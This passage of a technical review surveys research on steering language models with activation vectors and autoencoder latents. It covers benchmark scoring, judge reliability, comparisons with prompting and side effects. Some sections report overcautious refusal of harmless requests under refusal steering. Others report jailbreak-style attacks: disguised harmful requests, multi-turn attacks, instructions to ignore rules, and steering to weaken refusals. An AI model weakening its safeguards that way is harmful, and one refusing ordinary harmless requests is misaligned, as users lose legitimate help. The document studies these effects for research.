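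Wu and colleagues use separate ratings because, when they asked a judge for a single rating, it usually overlooked a missing concept if the response followed the instruction. They added a fluency rating because a model could otherwise score well with disconnected words about the concept and the instruction. The relevance rating covers only the topic. Its prompt tells the judge to disregard how informative the response is, so a false answer on the right subject can still get a 2.

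The formula allows only five scores: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. The judge's choice between 0 and 1 therefore affects the score far more than its choice between 1 and 2. If the other two ratings are 2, lowering the third from 2 to 1 reduces the score by 0.5, and lowering it from 1 to 0 reduces the score by 1.5. Since every score above 0 is at least 1, the average of 0.191 for autoencoder latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B means that at least about 81 per cent of those responses scored 0.

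An average score doesn't show how reliable a method is. Suppose method A gets ratings of (2, 2, 2) on half its responses and (2, 0, 2) on the rest, while method B always gets (1, 1, 1). Both have an average overall score of 1.0. Someone who can generate several responses and keep the best would prefer A, while someone who needs the concept in every response would prefer B. Other reasonable scores would separate the two methods. B is ahead on the share of responses with no zero rating (100 per cent against 50 per cent), and A is ahead on the ordinary average of the ratings (1.67 against 1).

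AxBench's concept scale gives a 0 to any response that lacks the concept, whether steering did nothing or pushed the model the opposite way. *Mind the Coherence Gap* uses a five-point scale that can register a reversal, because 3 means unchanged behaviour and 1 means the opposite of the requested behaviour. However, the post acknowledges that its scoring does not fully match what it set out to measure.

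### Choosing the strength on separate prompts

Wu and colleagues try 14 strengths for each concept. They choose the one with the best score on five instructions and report its score on five others. Reporting the score on the first five would exaggerate the effect. Suppose all 14 strengths are equally good, with a quarter of responses scoring 2 and the rest 0, for a true average of 0.5. With only five responses per strength, some will score higher by luck, and the best of the 14 will average about 1.2 if the results are independent. On new instructions, the same strength will average 0.5. The exaggeration would also make comparisons with prompting unfair, because a prompt has no strength to tune.

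With only five instructions, this procedure may choose a poor strength and understate what a method can do. Jørgensen and Hansen used 20 instructions for each latent. They chose the strength on 15, scored it on the other five, and repeated this with different splits of the 20.

### Four requirements from 2024

In 2024, Pres and colleagues proposed four requirements for evaluating steering:

- It should test open-ended writing.
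- It should take account of the probabilities the model gives to its words.
- It should allow comparisons between different behaviours.
- It should compare the results with an informative baseline, such as the unsteered model.

Pres and colleagues' own method used 50 open-ended prompts, for each of which GPT-4 had written one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that opposed it. They measured separately how steering changed the likelihood of each kind. When they tested the vector for short-term thinking on the quarter of examples where the unsteered model's preference was weakest, the normalised log-likelihood fell by 0.02 for the wanted continuations and by 0.05 for the unwanted ones. Subtracting one change from the other would have shown a gain of 0.03, even though the wanted text had become less likely. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that Llama 2 might not naturally write GPT-4's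 continuations, so their method does not fully meet the first requirement.

AxBench meets the first and third requirements, since it scores open-ended responses for 500 concepts on one scale. It does not meet the second, because its judge is given only the text and not the model's probabilities. It partly meets the fourth, because it compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning but leaves the unsteered model out of its main results. *Mind the Coherence Gap* includes an unsteered control but also does not measure probabilities. Gao and colleagues measure both probabilities and writing against unsteered models, but in separate tests, and they warn against comparing raw shifts between different ways of encoding the answers. SAEBench does not score open-ended writing.

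None of the four requirements asks whether the score agrees with human judgement.

### Whether judges agree with people

Wu and colleagues say that asking the judge for an explanation before its rating worked significantly better in their tests, but they don't report how often the judge agreed with people in those tests. Jørgensen and Hansen ran a small trial in which Danish bachelor students rated steered responses. The students tended to be more generous than the judge, GPT-4o-mini, on some ratings. They found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method over another, but a trial this small could easily miss such a bias. The paper gives neither the number of students nor a measure of agreement.

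Jørgensen and Hansen also print four responses that the judge gave a concept rating of 0, which they consider failures of the judge. With a latent labelled "training", the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth. With one labelled "spain", it wrote a code comment in Spanish. With "cavalry", it explained an ambiguous sentence about a chicken by discussing a horse, and with another latent it filled a restaurant tip calculation with gold, silver and bronze medals. The ratings are debatable rather than plainly wrong, since a horse, for example, is not cavalry. Three of the four responses also got a 0 for fluency or relevance, so a higher concept rating would have changed the overall score only for "cavalry".

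The judge made a clearer mistake on one of seven responses described as randomly chosen. Steered with a latent labelled as ornithology, the model described Walt Disney as a plain bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, with thrushes for parents. The judge rated the concept 0 and the other two criteria 1, so the overall score was 0. A concept rating of 1 would have raised it to 1.

A handful of examples is too few to estimate the judge's error rate, but even a modest rate would matter. If the judge rated a tenth of all responses (1, 0, 1) when people would have given them a concept rating of 1, correcting those ratings would raise the average score by 0.1, more than half of the 0.191 reported for autoencoder latents.

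AxBench includes an example whose ratings seem wrong. The concept was positive sentiment and the instruction was to explain natural selection. The response is full of laughter, picnics and joy, and the caption describes it as fluent but irrelevant, yet the printed ratings are 0 for the concept and 2 for relevance. The previous example has the same three ratings, so this may be a copying error rather than a failure of the judge.

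Gao and colleagues found much better agreement. Two people rated 180 of the written responses without knowing how the model had been steered, and a third settled disagreements. The judges' median rating had a correlation of 0.927 with the human scores. A correlation stays high even if the judges are always two points harsher, so the researchers also computed a weighted kappa, which drops when ratings differ in level. It was 0.929, where 1 is perfect agreement.

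This is good evidence that those three judges are reliable on hallucination, refusal and sycophancy. It doesn't validate AxBench's single judge on 500 concepts, or its ratings of fluency and relevance. The 180 responses also covered every behaviour and strength in the experiment, and agreement is easier on such a varied set than on responses from two methods that perform almost equally well. A newer model might make fewer errors than AxBench's current judge, but researchers would have to check its scores against human ratings and rescore the old responses before comparing results.

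A validated measure would have to agree with people on the comparisons researchers use it to make. For a benchmark of steering methods, people and the judge should rank the methods in the same order, even when their scores are close. Several people would need to rate each response, because their agreement with one another shows how much agreement to expect from a judge.

The measure would also need a unit with a clear meaning. An AxBench score of 0.5 could come from a quarter of responses being perfect or from half of them barely passing. A clearer unit would be the share of responses that people accept as expressing the concept, addressing the request and reading naturally.

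Finally, the ranking of the vectors should stay the same under another reasonable score. It did not in Gao and colleagues' results, where the refusal vector did better than the sycophancy vector on multiple-choice questions but worse in writing. When two scores disagree like this, a researcher can rank the vectors only for a particular use, such as answering fixed questions or writing freely.

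## How feature steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

Someone who wants a model to bring up a subject can also ask for it in the prompt or fine-tune the model on suitable examples. In January 2025, Wu and colleagues used AxBench to compare these options with steering vectors and autoencoder latents. Prompting performed best, and the latents performed much worse.

The benchmark takes its concepts from labels that a language model wrote for latents in the Gemma Scope autoencoders. It has 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the model under test wrote 72 ordinary responses. Each set of 144 examples cost less than a cent. The steering methods used the best of 14 strengths for each concept. Scores run from 0 to 2.

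To test prompting, they had a language model write an instruction to include the concept, then put that instruction before each request. They also tried three kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights, LoRA trains small matrices that are added to the weights, and LoReFT leaves the weights unchanged and trains a small transformation of the activations. ReFT-r1, a method introduced in the paper, trains a single vector both to detect the concept and to make responses containing it more likely.

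The detection column gives the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. Both columns are averages over the four layers, except for full fine-tuning, which the researchers tested only on the smaller model and 20 concepts.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
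| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting outscored LoReFT only on the larger model, Gemma 2 9B, by 1.07 to 0.77. On Gemma 2 2B, both scored about 0.71. Difference-in-means beat autoencoder latents much less consistently than prompting did. Wu and colleagues compared scores concept by concept, counting each tie as half a win. Against the latents, prompting won 94.5 per cent of these comparisons and difference-in-means won 58.7 per cent. At layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, difference-in-means won only 52.2 per cent.

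### Objections to the autoencoder result

In AxBench, the autoencoder method steers towards each concept using the latent labelled with that concept, so a wrong label almost guarantees a low score. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the result. To correct for this, they used the labelled examples to find the latent that best detected each concept. Steering did not improve, although detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which shows that many of the original latents had been poor matches for their labels.

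Arad and colleagues got better results when they chose latents by their effect on the output, using an output-score filter. Counting only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, they found that latents steered better than any other representation-based method at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B and reached 90.7 per cent of the best method's score at layer 20.

Another objection is that AxBench uses one latent per concept, although an autoencoder may split a concept among several. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents whose vectors resemble a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, which suggests adding split latents to the selection. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, tested a combination of latents on safety tasks. They kept the latents that were active more strongly and more often on safe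 answers than on unsafe ones, and decoded the differences in activation into one vector. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, this raised the average rate of safe responses from 83.9 to 97.6 per cent, compared with 94.6 per cent for a baseline based on AxBench's autoencoder method. The advantage over that baseline was smaller in the base version of Gemma 2 9B (83.5 against 81.0 per cent) and in Llama 3.1 8B (72.2 against 71.4 per cent).

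The combined vector is also hard to attribute to a few interpretable features, because Wang, Xu and colleagues set their selection thresholds at the top 35 per cent, which can admit a great many latents. If they had kept every latent, decoding the differences would have reproduced the ordinary activation difference, apart from the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Their method therefore lies somewhere between steering with a latent and filtering a difference-in-means vector.

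Mismatched autoencoders may have lowered the latents' scores, but they probably weren't the main problem. To steer the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, Wu and colleagues had to use autoencoders trained on the base model, because none existed for the instruction-tuned version. Latents did no better in Gemma 2 9B, where matching autoencoders were available. They scored 0.191 and 0.140 there, against 0.177 and 0.151 in the smaller model.

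Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. That matters when measuring how well a direction captures a concept, but less to someone who just wants the model to behave differently. Even without prompting in the comparison, the latents trail ReFT-r1, which also adds one vector at one layer and scored more than three times as high. ReFT-r1 had the advantage of training on responses by GPT-4o-mini, which also serves as the judge. But difference-in-means used the same responses and scored only 0.239, so access to them can't explain most of ReFT-r1's lead.

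### Relabelling latents with Stack Exchange tags

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued that AxBench had underestimated autoencoders. They replaced the machine-written labels with tags that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. They measured the share of a post's tokens on which each latent in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, they counted the latent as predicting a tag, then compared these predictions with the real tags.

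An ordinary F1 score depends on how common a tag is, so they used a calibrated version:

F1ᶜ = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP is the number of posts where the latent correctly predicts the tag, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The share of posts with the tag is π, and π₀ is a reference share, set to 0.001. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a latent picks out 60 of them plus 10 others. The ordinary F1 score is 0.71. With calibration, each false alarm counts about ten times as much, and the score falls to 0.46. Calibration favours latents that respond almost exclusively to one topic.

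Jørgensen and Hansen discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best matches. They steered with each match at 20 strengths, from 100 to 575, and chose the strength separately for each. They say this differs from AxBench, which they describe as using one strength for all latents. But Wu and colleagues say they chose a strength for each concept in AxBench, so individual tuning probably explains little of the improvement, although Jørgensen and Hansen had more instructions to choose from.

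With tags from several forums, the latents scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference (0.602 at layer 20 and 0.580 at layer 31), but prompting with the same tags still scored higher. The latents and prompting were nearly equal on the concept rating alone, so most of the difference must have come from relevance and fluency. For example, with the "China" latent amplified, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending Beijing. The answer got full marks for the concept but 0 for relevance, and so 0 overall. The "alcohol" latent interfered less. When asked for "good evening" in French, the model correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5.

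Jørgensen and Hansen developed the procedure on layer 32 and seven of the forums, then applied it unchanged to layer 17 and the other four forums. However, they could not use it to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the public autoencoders for that model.

They also tested whether sparsity mattered. Their main autoencoders had about 131,000 latents and an L0 of only 10 or 11, far lower than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would recommend. Autoencoders with a higher L0 steered about equally well. Jørgensen and Hansen contrast this with Wang and colleagues' finding that the link between interpretability and steering was strongest in the sparsest autoencoders. The two findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues measured whether more interpretable autoencoders steered better, not whether sparser ones did.

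The scores were higher partly because the labels were better and partly because matching latents to tags had picked out latents that were easier to steer with. When Jørgensen and Hansen compared their selected latents with random ones, using the original machine-written labels for both, the selected latents still steered better, even without the output-score filter.

The comparison with LoRA has a serious weakness, because the two methods were tested on different concepts. LoRA was scored on AxBench's own 500 concepts at each layer, while feature steering was scored on Stack Exchange tags that were included only if a latent already matched them well. The tags also seem to have been easier, because prompting scored higher on them than on AxBench's labels, and LoRA might have too. LoRA was also a modest baseline, since LoReFT scored higher on the same model (0.777 and 0.764).

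This difference also helps explain why relabelling succeeded where Wu and colleagues' search with labelled examples had failed. Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for every concept on their list, including concepts that no latent could produce. Jørgensen and Hansen started from the latents and could leave out such concepts. Their results are good evidence that some latents steer well towards ordinary topics, and that human tags can identify them. Running LoRA and difference-in-means on the same tags would show whether those latents have any advantage over other methods.

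### Autoencoder latents against activation differences

Other direct comparisons give mixed results. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compared single latents with average activation differences on formatting instructions and school mathematics. To find a latent, Xie listed those most active at the end of prompts with an instruction or worked examples, then removed any that were also among the most active without them. The table gives percentage accuracy. In the last column, the prompt contained the formatting instruction or eight worked examples. GSM8K and SVAMP are sets of mathematical word problems.

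| Task and model | One latent | Activation difference | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase, Gemma 2 9B | 92.2 | 95.6 | 80.0 |
| Uppercase, Gemma 2 9B | 81.6 | 65.5 | 70.1 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2 2B | 18.9 | 13.0 | 27.3 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B | 52.2 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| SVAMP, Gemma 2 9B | 70.8 | 56.0 | 80.6 |

Steering with the activation difference made the model write in JSON with 97.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 43.9 per cent for the best latent. The two methods were roughly equal at making it answer in a particular language. Xie found no suitable latent for instructions to include a given word, because the most active latents were almost the same with and without the instruction.

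The results for mathematics may have little to do with reasoning, because the vectors may have done little more than choose how the answer began. Steering Gemma 2 2B with the chosen latent was about as effective as adding the word "Since" to the prompt, which gave 18.4 per cent on GSM8K. In Gemma 2 9B, the activation difference made the model start with "First", and adding that word by hand gave 58.2 per cent. Xie also reduced the steering strength rapidly after the first few tokens, because constant steering produced "Since Since Since".

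On the safety tasks, Wang, Xu and colleagues found almost no difference between AxBench's autoencoder method and contrastive activation addition. The autoencoder method's rate of safe responses was 0.5 points lower in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, 1.1 points higher in the base model and 0.6 points higher in Llama. Their combined vector beat contrastive activation addition in all three models, by 1.5 to 3.6 points, with both vectors scaled to the same length.

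### Learned vectors catch up with prompting

The largest gains since AxBench have come from training steering vectors on examples. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, a training method that uses pairs of responses to the same request, one with the concept and one without. Adding the vector should make the response with the concept more probable than the one without. Removing the vector's direction from the activations should make the ordinary response more probable.

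*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to produce steering vectors from a description of the concept. The best version of this network also takes as input the model's activations on the user's request, so every request gets its own vector. Heyman and Vandeputte used PSR, which learns how strongly to steer at each token by imitating the effects of a prompt.

The table shows AxBench scores at layer 20, except that PSR here steers every layer.

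| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder latent | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, one vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

More careful training accounts for about 60 per cent of the gain from ReFT-r1 to RePS on Gemma 2 9B. Wu, Yu and colleagues also trained a vector with the older objective, which only makes the wanted responses more probable, but tuned its settings and varied the steering strength during training. This vector scored 0.788.

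Prompting still outperformed steering in larger models. On 100 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, a RePS vector scored 1.269 and prompting scored 1.547. These scores are not directly comparable with those for Gemma 2, because the researchers allowed longer responses and expanded the training data for Gemma 3.

HyperSteer's leads over prompting, 0.011 and 0.016, are too small to mean much, and they apply only to concepts in its training data. On new concepts, HyperSteer scored 0.608 and 0.934, while prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091. Much of HyperSteer's performance depends on adapting the vector to the request. Without this, it scored 0.512 and 0.751 on the training concepts.

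PSR has the clearest lead over prompting because its answers get higher concept ratings, but on the smaller model they were noticeably less relevant to the request. Prompting also did better on some tests of formatting instructions. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7 per cent of these instructions when prompted, at most 71.9 per cent when steered with PSR, and 93.1 per cent when a prompt was combined with single-layer PSR. For many practical purposes, steering may be more useful as an addition to a prompt than as a replacement for one.

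None of these methods uses an autoencoder to find its vectors, so their results don't strengthen the case for autoencoder latents. They do show that activation steering can compete with prompting when researchers have examples to train on. All of these results came from training on AxBench's examples, so the methods may have learned what scores well on the benchmark as well as how to express a concept.

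### Reasons to steer anyway

Researchers can continuously adjust the strength of a steering vector, whereas the wording of a prompt gives only rough control. Wang, Xu and colleagues adjusted steering strength to change how long a reasoning model thought before answering. Wu, Yu and colleagues scaled the effect of LoRA, a fine-tuning method, in the same way, so adjustable strength isn't unique to steering.

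Steering can also be harder for a user to override. Wu, Yu and colleagues gave models 20 rules to follow, then put an instruction to ignore them in the user's message. On Gemma 3 27B, a RePS vector scored 0.734 out of 2, compared with 0.275 for a system prompt placed before the message and 0.135 for one placed after it. In a separate test without such attacks, prompting was better at keeping a concept out of the answer, scoring 1.258 against 1.031 for steering. Steering may therefore suit someone who controls the model but not the messages sent to it. It requires access to the model's activations, which users of a proprietary model usually lack.

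Some concepts, such as a particular writer's style, are easier to show than to describe. A vector built from examples doesn't need a description, and a few examples may be enough. With only four, Wang, Xu and colleagues raised the rate of safe responses on one test from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent. AxBench doesn't measure this advantage. Every concept in it comes with a written description that can be used in a prompt, so it leaves out the cases where prompting should work least well.

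Jørgensen and Hansen think steering with latents is mainly useful for research. They call it "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in a finished product. Researchers can use it to test whether a label describes something the latent causes or only the texts that activate it. Jørgensen and Hansen's latents mostly passed this test, even when the two selected latents using only the posts that activated them, without the output score. Even if prompting scores better, it can't replace steering for this use, because a prompt can't test what a particular latent does.

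## What else changes: side effects and lost capability

AxBench rates a steered response for relevance and fluency, but it doesn't test whether the steered model has become worse at mathematics, more biased or easier to misuse. To find such side effects, researchers give the steered and unsteered models the same tests on other subjects and compare the scores.

### Bias latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

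An early study of this kind, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), appeared five months after the Golden Gate demonstration and used the same model. The researchers chose 29 latents related to social bias and political ideology and steered with each at factors from −20 to 20. They measured general ability with biomedical questions and with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. None of the latents greatly lowered accuracy at factors between −5 and 5, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

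Even within the range that seemed safe, steering had unexpected effects that a test of general knowledge would have missed. One latent responds to discussions of gender bias. Raising its steering factor from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10 per cent and its age bias score by 13 per cent, even though discussions of age bias don't necessarily activate the latent. Over the same range, an anti-abortion latent increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a latent about immigration itself changed that share by only 3.9 points.

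Amplifying a latent for "multiple perspectives" had a useful side effect. It lowered bias scores in all nine categories tested without reducing accuracy on the bias questions. In preliminary experiments on abortion and immigration, Anthropic found that prompts were about as specific as steering, so they had side effects too. The study covered only 29 of millions of latents, and its accuracy figures were noisy because they came from ten sampled answers per question.

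Later work on bias also shows why one test isn't enough. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues tuned steering vectors for eight kinds of bias on BBQ, the benchmark Anthropic had used. Scores improved by 12.8 per cent on BBQ and 8.3 per cent on a second benchmark, but by only 1 per cent on a third.

### Lost accuracy on harmless questions

Steering can also damage abilities with no obvious connection to its target. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests more often. They recorded which latents were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, amplified the candidates, and kept the one that increased refusals most consistently. They then clamped it to 10 or 12.

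The table gives percentages. The refusal columns come from Wild Guard, a benchmark that includes harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. Attention steering makes some of the model's attention heads focus more on a safety instruction in the prompt.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
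| Safety instruction | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Attention steering | 91.6 | 56.4 | 56.3 | 69.1 |
| Latent clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Latent clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

The model never refused a benchmark question, so excessive refusal can't explain the lower scores on MMLU and GSM8K. Guessing would score 25 per cent on MMLU, so clamping the latent to 12 removed about three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be entangled with general ability. However, attention steering, which doesn't clamp this latent, produced a similar refusal rate and a similar loss of capability, so the loss may not be specific to the latent.

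The safety instruction alone was less effective than clamping the latent against single harmful requests, but slightly more effective in long conversations designed to wear down the model's resistance. The average success rate of these multi-turn attacks fell from 55.9 per cent to 29.4 per cent with the instruction and to 32.6 per cent with the latent clamped to 12.

More recently, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a description such as "be humorous" into changes to several latents. They applied it to two Llama models, using 14 descriptions and 171 MMLU questions. The models had to write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the writing showed the requested behaviour on a scale from 1 to 5.

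| Method | Behaviour, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Behaviour, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.78 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 85.5% |
| Prompting | 2.98 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 73.4% |
| Auto Steer and prompting | 3.86 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 79.0% |

The paper emphasises that accuracy was 20 and 13.5 points lower with Auto Steer than with prompting. Compared with the unsteered models, it was 18 and 12 points lower. Coherence, also rated out of 5, fell from 4.57 to 2.24 in the smaller model and from 4.95 to 3.89 in the larger one. The loss of accuracy varied greatly with the behaviour. When Auto Steer made the smaller model more "educational and accessible", accuracy fell to 24.7 per cent, about the level of guessing. Making it more concise left accuracy at 60.8 per cent.

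Sprejer and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the steering mechanism, since prompting for the same behaviours didn't lower accuracy. But the prompts barely changed the behaviour, raising the average rating by 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.02 in the larger one, so it's unclear whether a prompt that made the model as humorous or emotional as steering did would also lower accuracy. They also tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, and a weaker setting might have given a better balance between behaviour and accuracy. In the smaller model, adding a prompt to Auto Steer improved both.

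### Spread between safety behaviours

Steering a model to fix one safety problem might create another. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five ways of building and applying vectors on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, then measured changes in the other safety behaviours across 18 datasets. Making a model refuse less is an attack, but it shows what else changes when safeguards weaken.

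They call the unintended change entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

The average covers every dataset outside the target behaviour. If steering lowers the score on one of four such datasets by 20 percentage points and leaves the others unchanged, the entanglement is 10 points. The plain average loss is 5 points, and the entanglement is higher because squaring gives large changes more weight. Squaring also removes the sign, so a 20-point improvement would count as much as a 20-point loss.

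All five methods had substantial side effects on other behaviours. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and favouring particular brands, were the most vulnerable, with losses of up to 76 per cent. Steering a model to refuse fewer requests lowered its scores on commonsense moral questions by up to 26 per cent. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by as much as 25 per cent to the right in one case and 28 per cent to the left in another, so a developer can't assume that a side effect seen in one model will go in the same direction in another.

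Siu and colleagues had already excluded the most disruptive settings from their standard test. They discarded any combination of layer and strength with an average KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. KL divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions, in this case the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. A setting that causes little change on average on ordinary instructions can still cause a large change on questions about morality or politics.

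### Eleven side effects in one score

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerScope, which compares methods over a wider range of side effects. It tests 23 methods on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Nineteen change activations, two are forms of prompting, and two are forms of fine-tuning. Of its 15 measures, one rates the target concept, 11 cover side effects, and three test how methods depend on their training examples and transfer to other languages.

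The side-effect measures cover relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the width of its scale and average the results:

combined side effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

A fall from 2.0 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 2 gives d = 0.25, and a fall in accuracy from 70 to 60 per cent gives d = 0.10. Improvements count as negative losses, so a rise of 0.2 in one score cancels a fall of 0.2 in another when the average is taken. SteeringSafety's formula would count both changes.

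Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had larger combined side effects. As in AxBench, a language model wrote the prompts. For methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew with the target effect. A-PSR, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that steers every layer, raised the concept rating on Gemma 2 9B by 1.30 points out of 2, with a combined side effect of 0.12. Its scores therefore fell by an average of 12 per cent of each test's scale, which could mean similar losses on every test or severe losses on a few.

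Despite this result, someone might accept A-PSR's drawbacks because it can express a concept more strongly than the main prompting baseline. Steering with autoencoder latents had a much worse tradeoff. With 50 text concepts in English on the 9B model, it raised the concept rating by 0.20 but lowered relevance by 0.30 and fluency by 0.23, all on scales from 0 to 2.

The combined score gives equal weight to all 11 measures, but a tutoring company might care most about mathematics and a bank about harmful requests. So Yang and colleagues recalculated it with a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting while also having smaller side effects. When every set of weights was equally likely, no method did in 99.8 per cent of cases on the smaller model and 99.9 per cent on the larger one. When the weights tended to concentrate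 on a few measures, these figures fell to 88.6 and 92.1 per cent.

The result therefore holds under most weightings of these 11 measures, but a developer who cares about only a few of them could reach a different conclusion. Changing the weights also can't account for side effects that SteerScope doesn't measure, such as the political shifts in SteeringSafety.

### Side effects in other languages

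Side effects also depend on the language of the request. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using English requests, then tested it on matching requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows changes from the unsteered Gemma 2 9B on 50 text concepts, with ratings out of 2. Retention is the gain in the AxBench score in the other four languages divided by the gain in English. The fixed instruction is to include the concept even if it makes no sense.

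| Method | Concept gain, English / other | Relevance loss, English / other | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.95 |
| Fixed instruction | 1.45 / 1.46 | 0.51 / 0.70 | 0.86 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.96 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 / 1.32 | 0.44 / 0.82 | 0.76 |
| RePS | 1.39 / 1.34 | 0.66 / 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.88 |
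| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 / 1.24 | 0.91 / 1.27 | 0.61 |

The concept gains carried over to other languages almost completely, but the responses became less relevant. HyperSteer's relevance loss, for example, nearly doubled. A developer who checked only the concept rating would conclude that the vectors worked equally well in every language. On the larger model, A-PSR retained about as much of its gain as prompting did. On the smaller model, prompting retained 100 per cent of its gain, A-PSR retained 92 per cent, and HyperSteer and RePS retained only 57 per cent.

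A demanding prompt such as the fixed instruction can also reduce relevance. On these English requests, responses with the fixed instruction expressed the concept about as strongly as those with A-PSR but lost more than twice as much relevance.

### Setting a limit on lost capability

Someone steering a model can decide in advance how much degradation to allow. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) does this for contrastive activation addition. Raj steers seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, up and down in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, giving 56 combinations.

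For each behaviour and model, Raj chose the layer where steering changed the behaviour most. Raj then tried four steering strengths in each direction at that layer and measured the change in accuracy on three tests: MMLU, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Raj limited this change to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points and chose the strength with the largest behavioural effect among those within the limit on all three tests. If no useful strength qualified, Raj left the model unsteered. Raj then retested these settings unchanged on new questions.

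Another sample of questions could give a larger loss than the one measured, so Raj uses the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy to decide whether a setting is within budget. Raj calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test questions, with repeats allowed, and recording how much the change in accuracy varies.

Suppose steering makes 60 of 1,500 answers wrong that were right before, and makes 45 right that were wrong before. Accuracy falls by 15 answers, or 1 percentage point. The standard error of this change is about 0.68 points, so with a two-sided interval the lower bound is

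−1.0 − 1.96 × 0.68 ≈ −2.3 points

This setting passes a budget of 3 points but fails a budget of 1, although the measured loss is exactly 1 point.

A setting can fail the strictest budget, 1 point, even with no measured loss. If steering makes 50 of 1,500 answers wrong and 50 others right, the lower bound is about −1.3 points. When gains and losses are equal, a setting can change at most 58 of the 1,500 answers and still meet the 1-point budget. Raj acknowledges that sampling error may account for some of the failures at this budget.

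A setting survived the retest if the behaviour still clearly changed in the intended direction and all three capability tests stayed within budget.

| Budget | Steered settings chosen, out of 56 | Survived | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

With the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the capability limit. The behavioural effect was much easier to reproduce than the low capability loss. Raising the budget from 3 to 5 points added only three successful settings.

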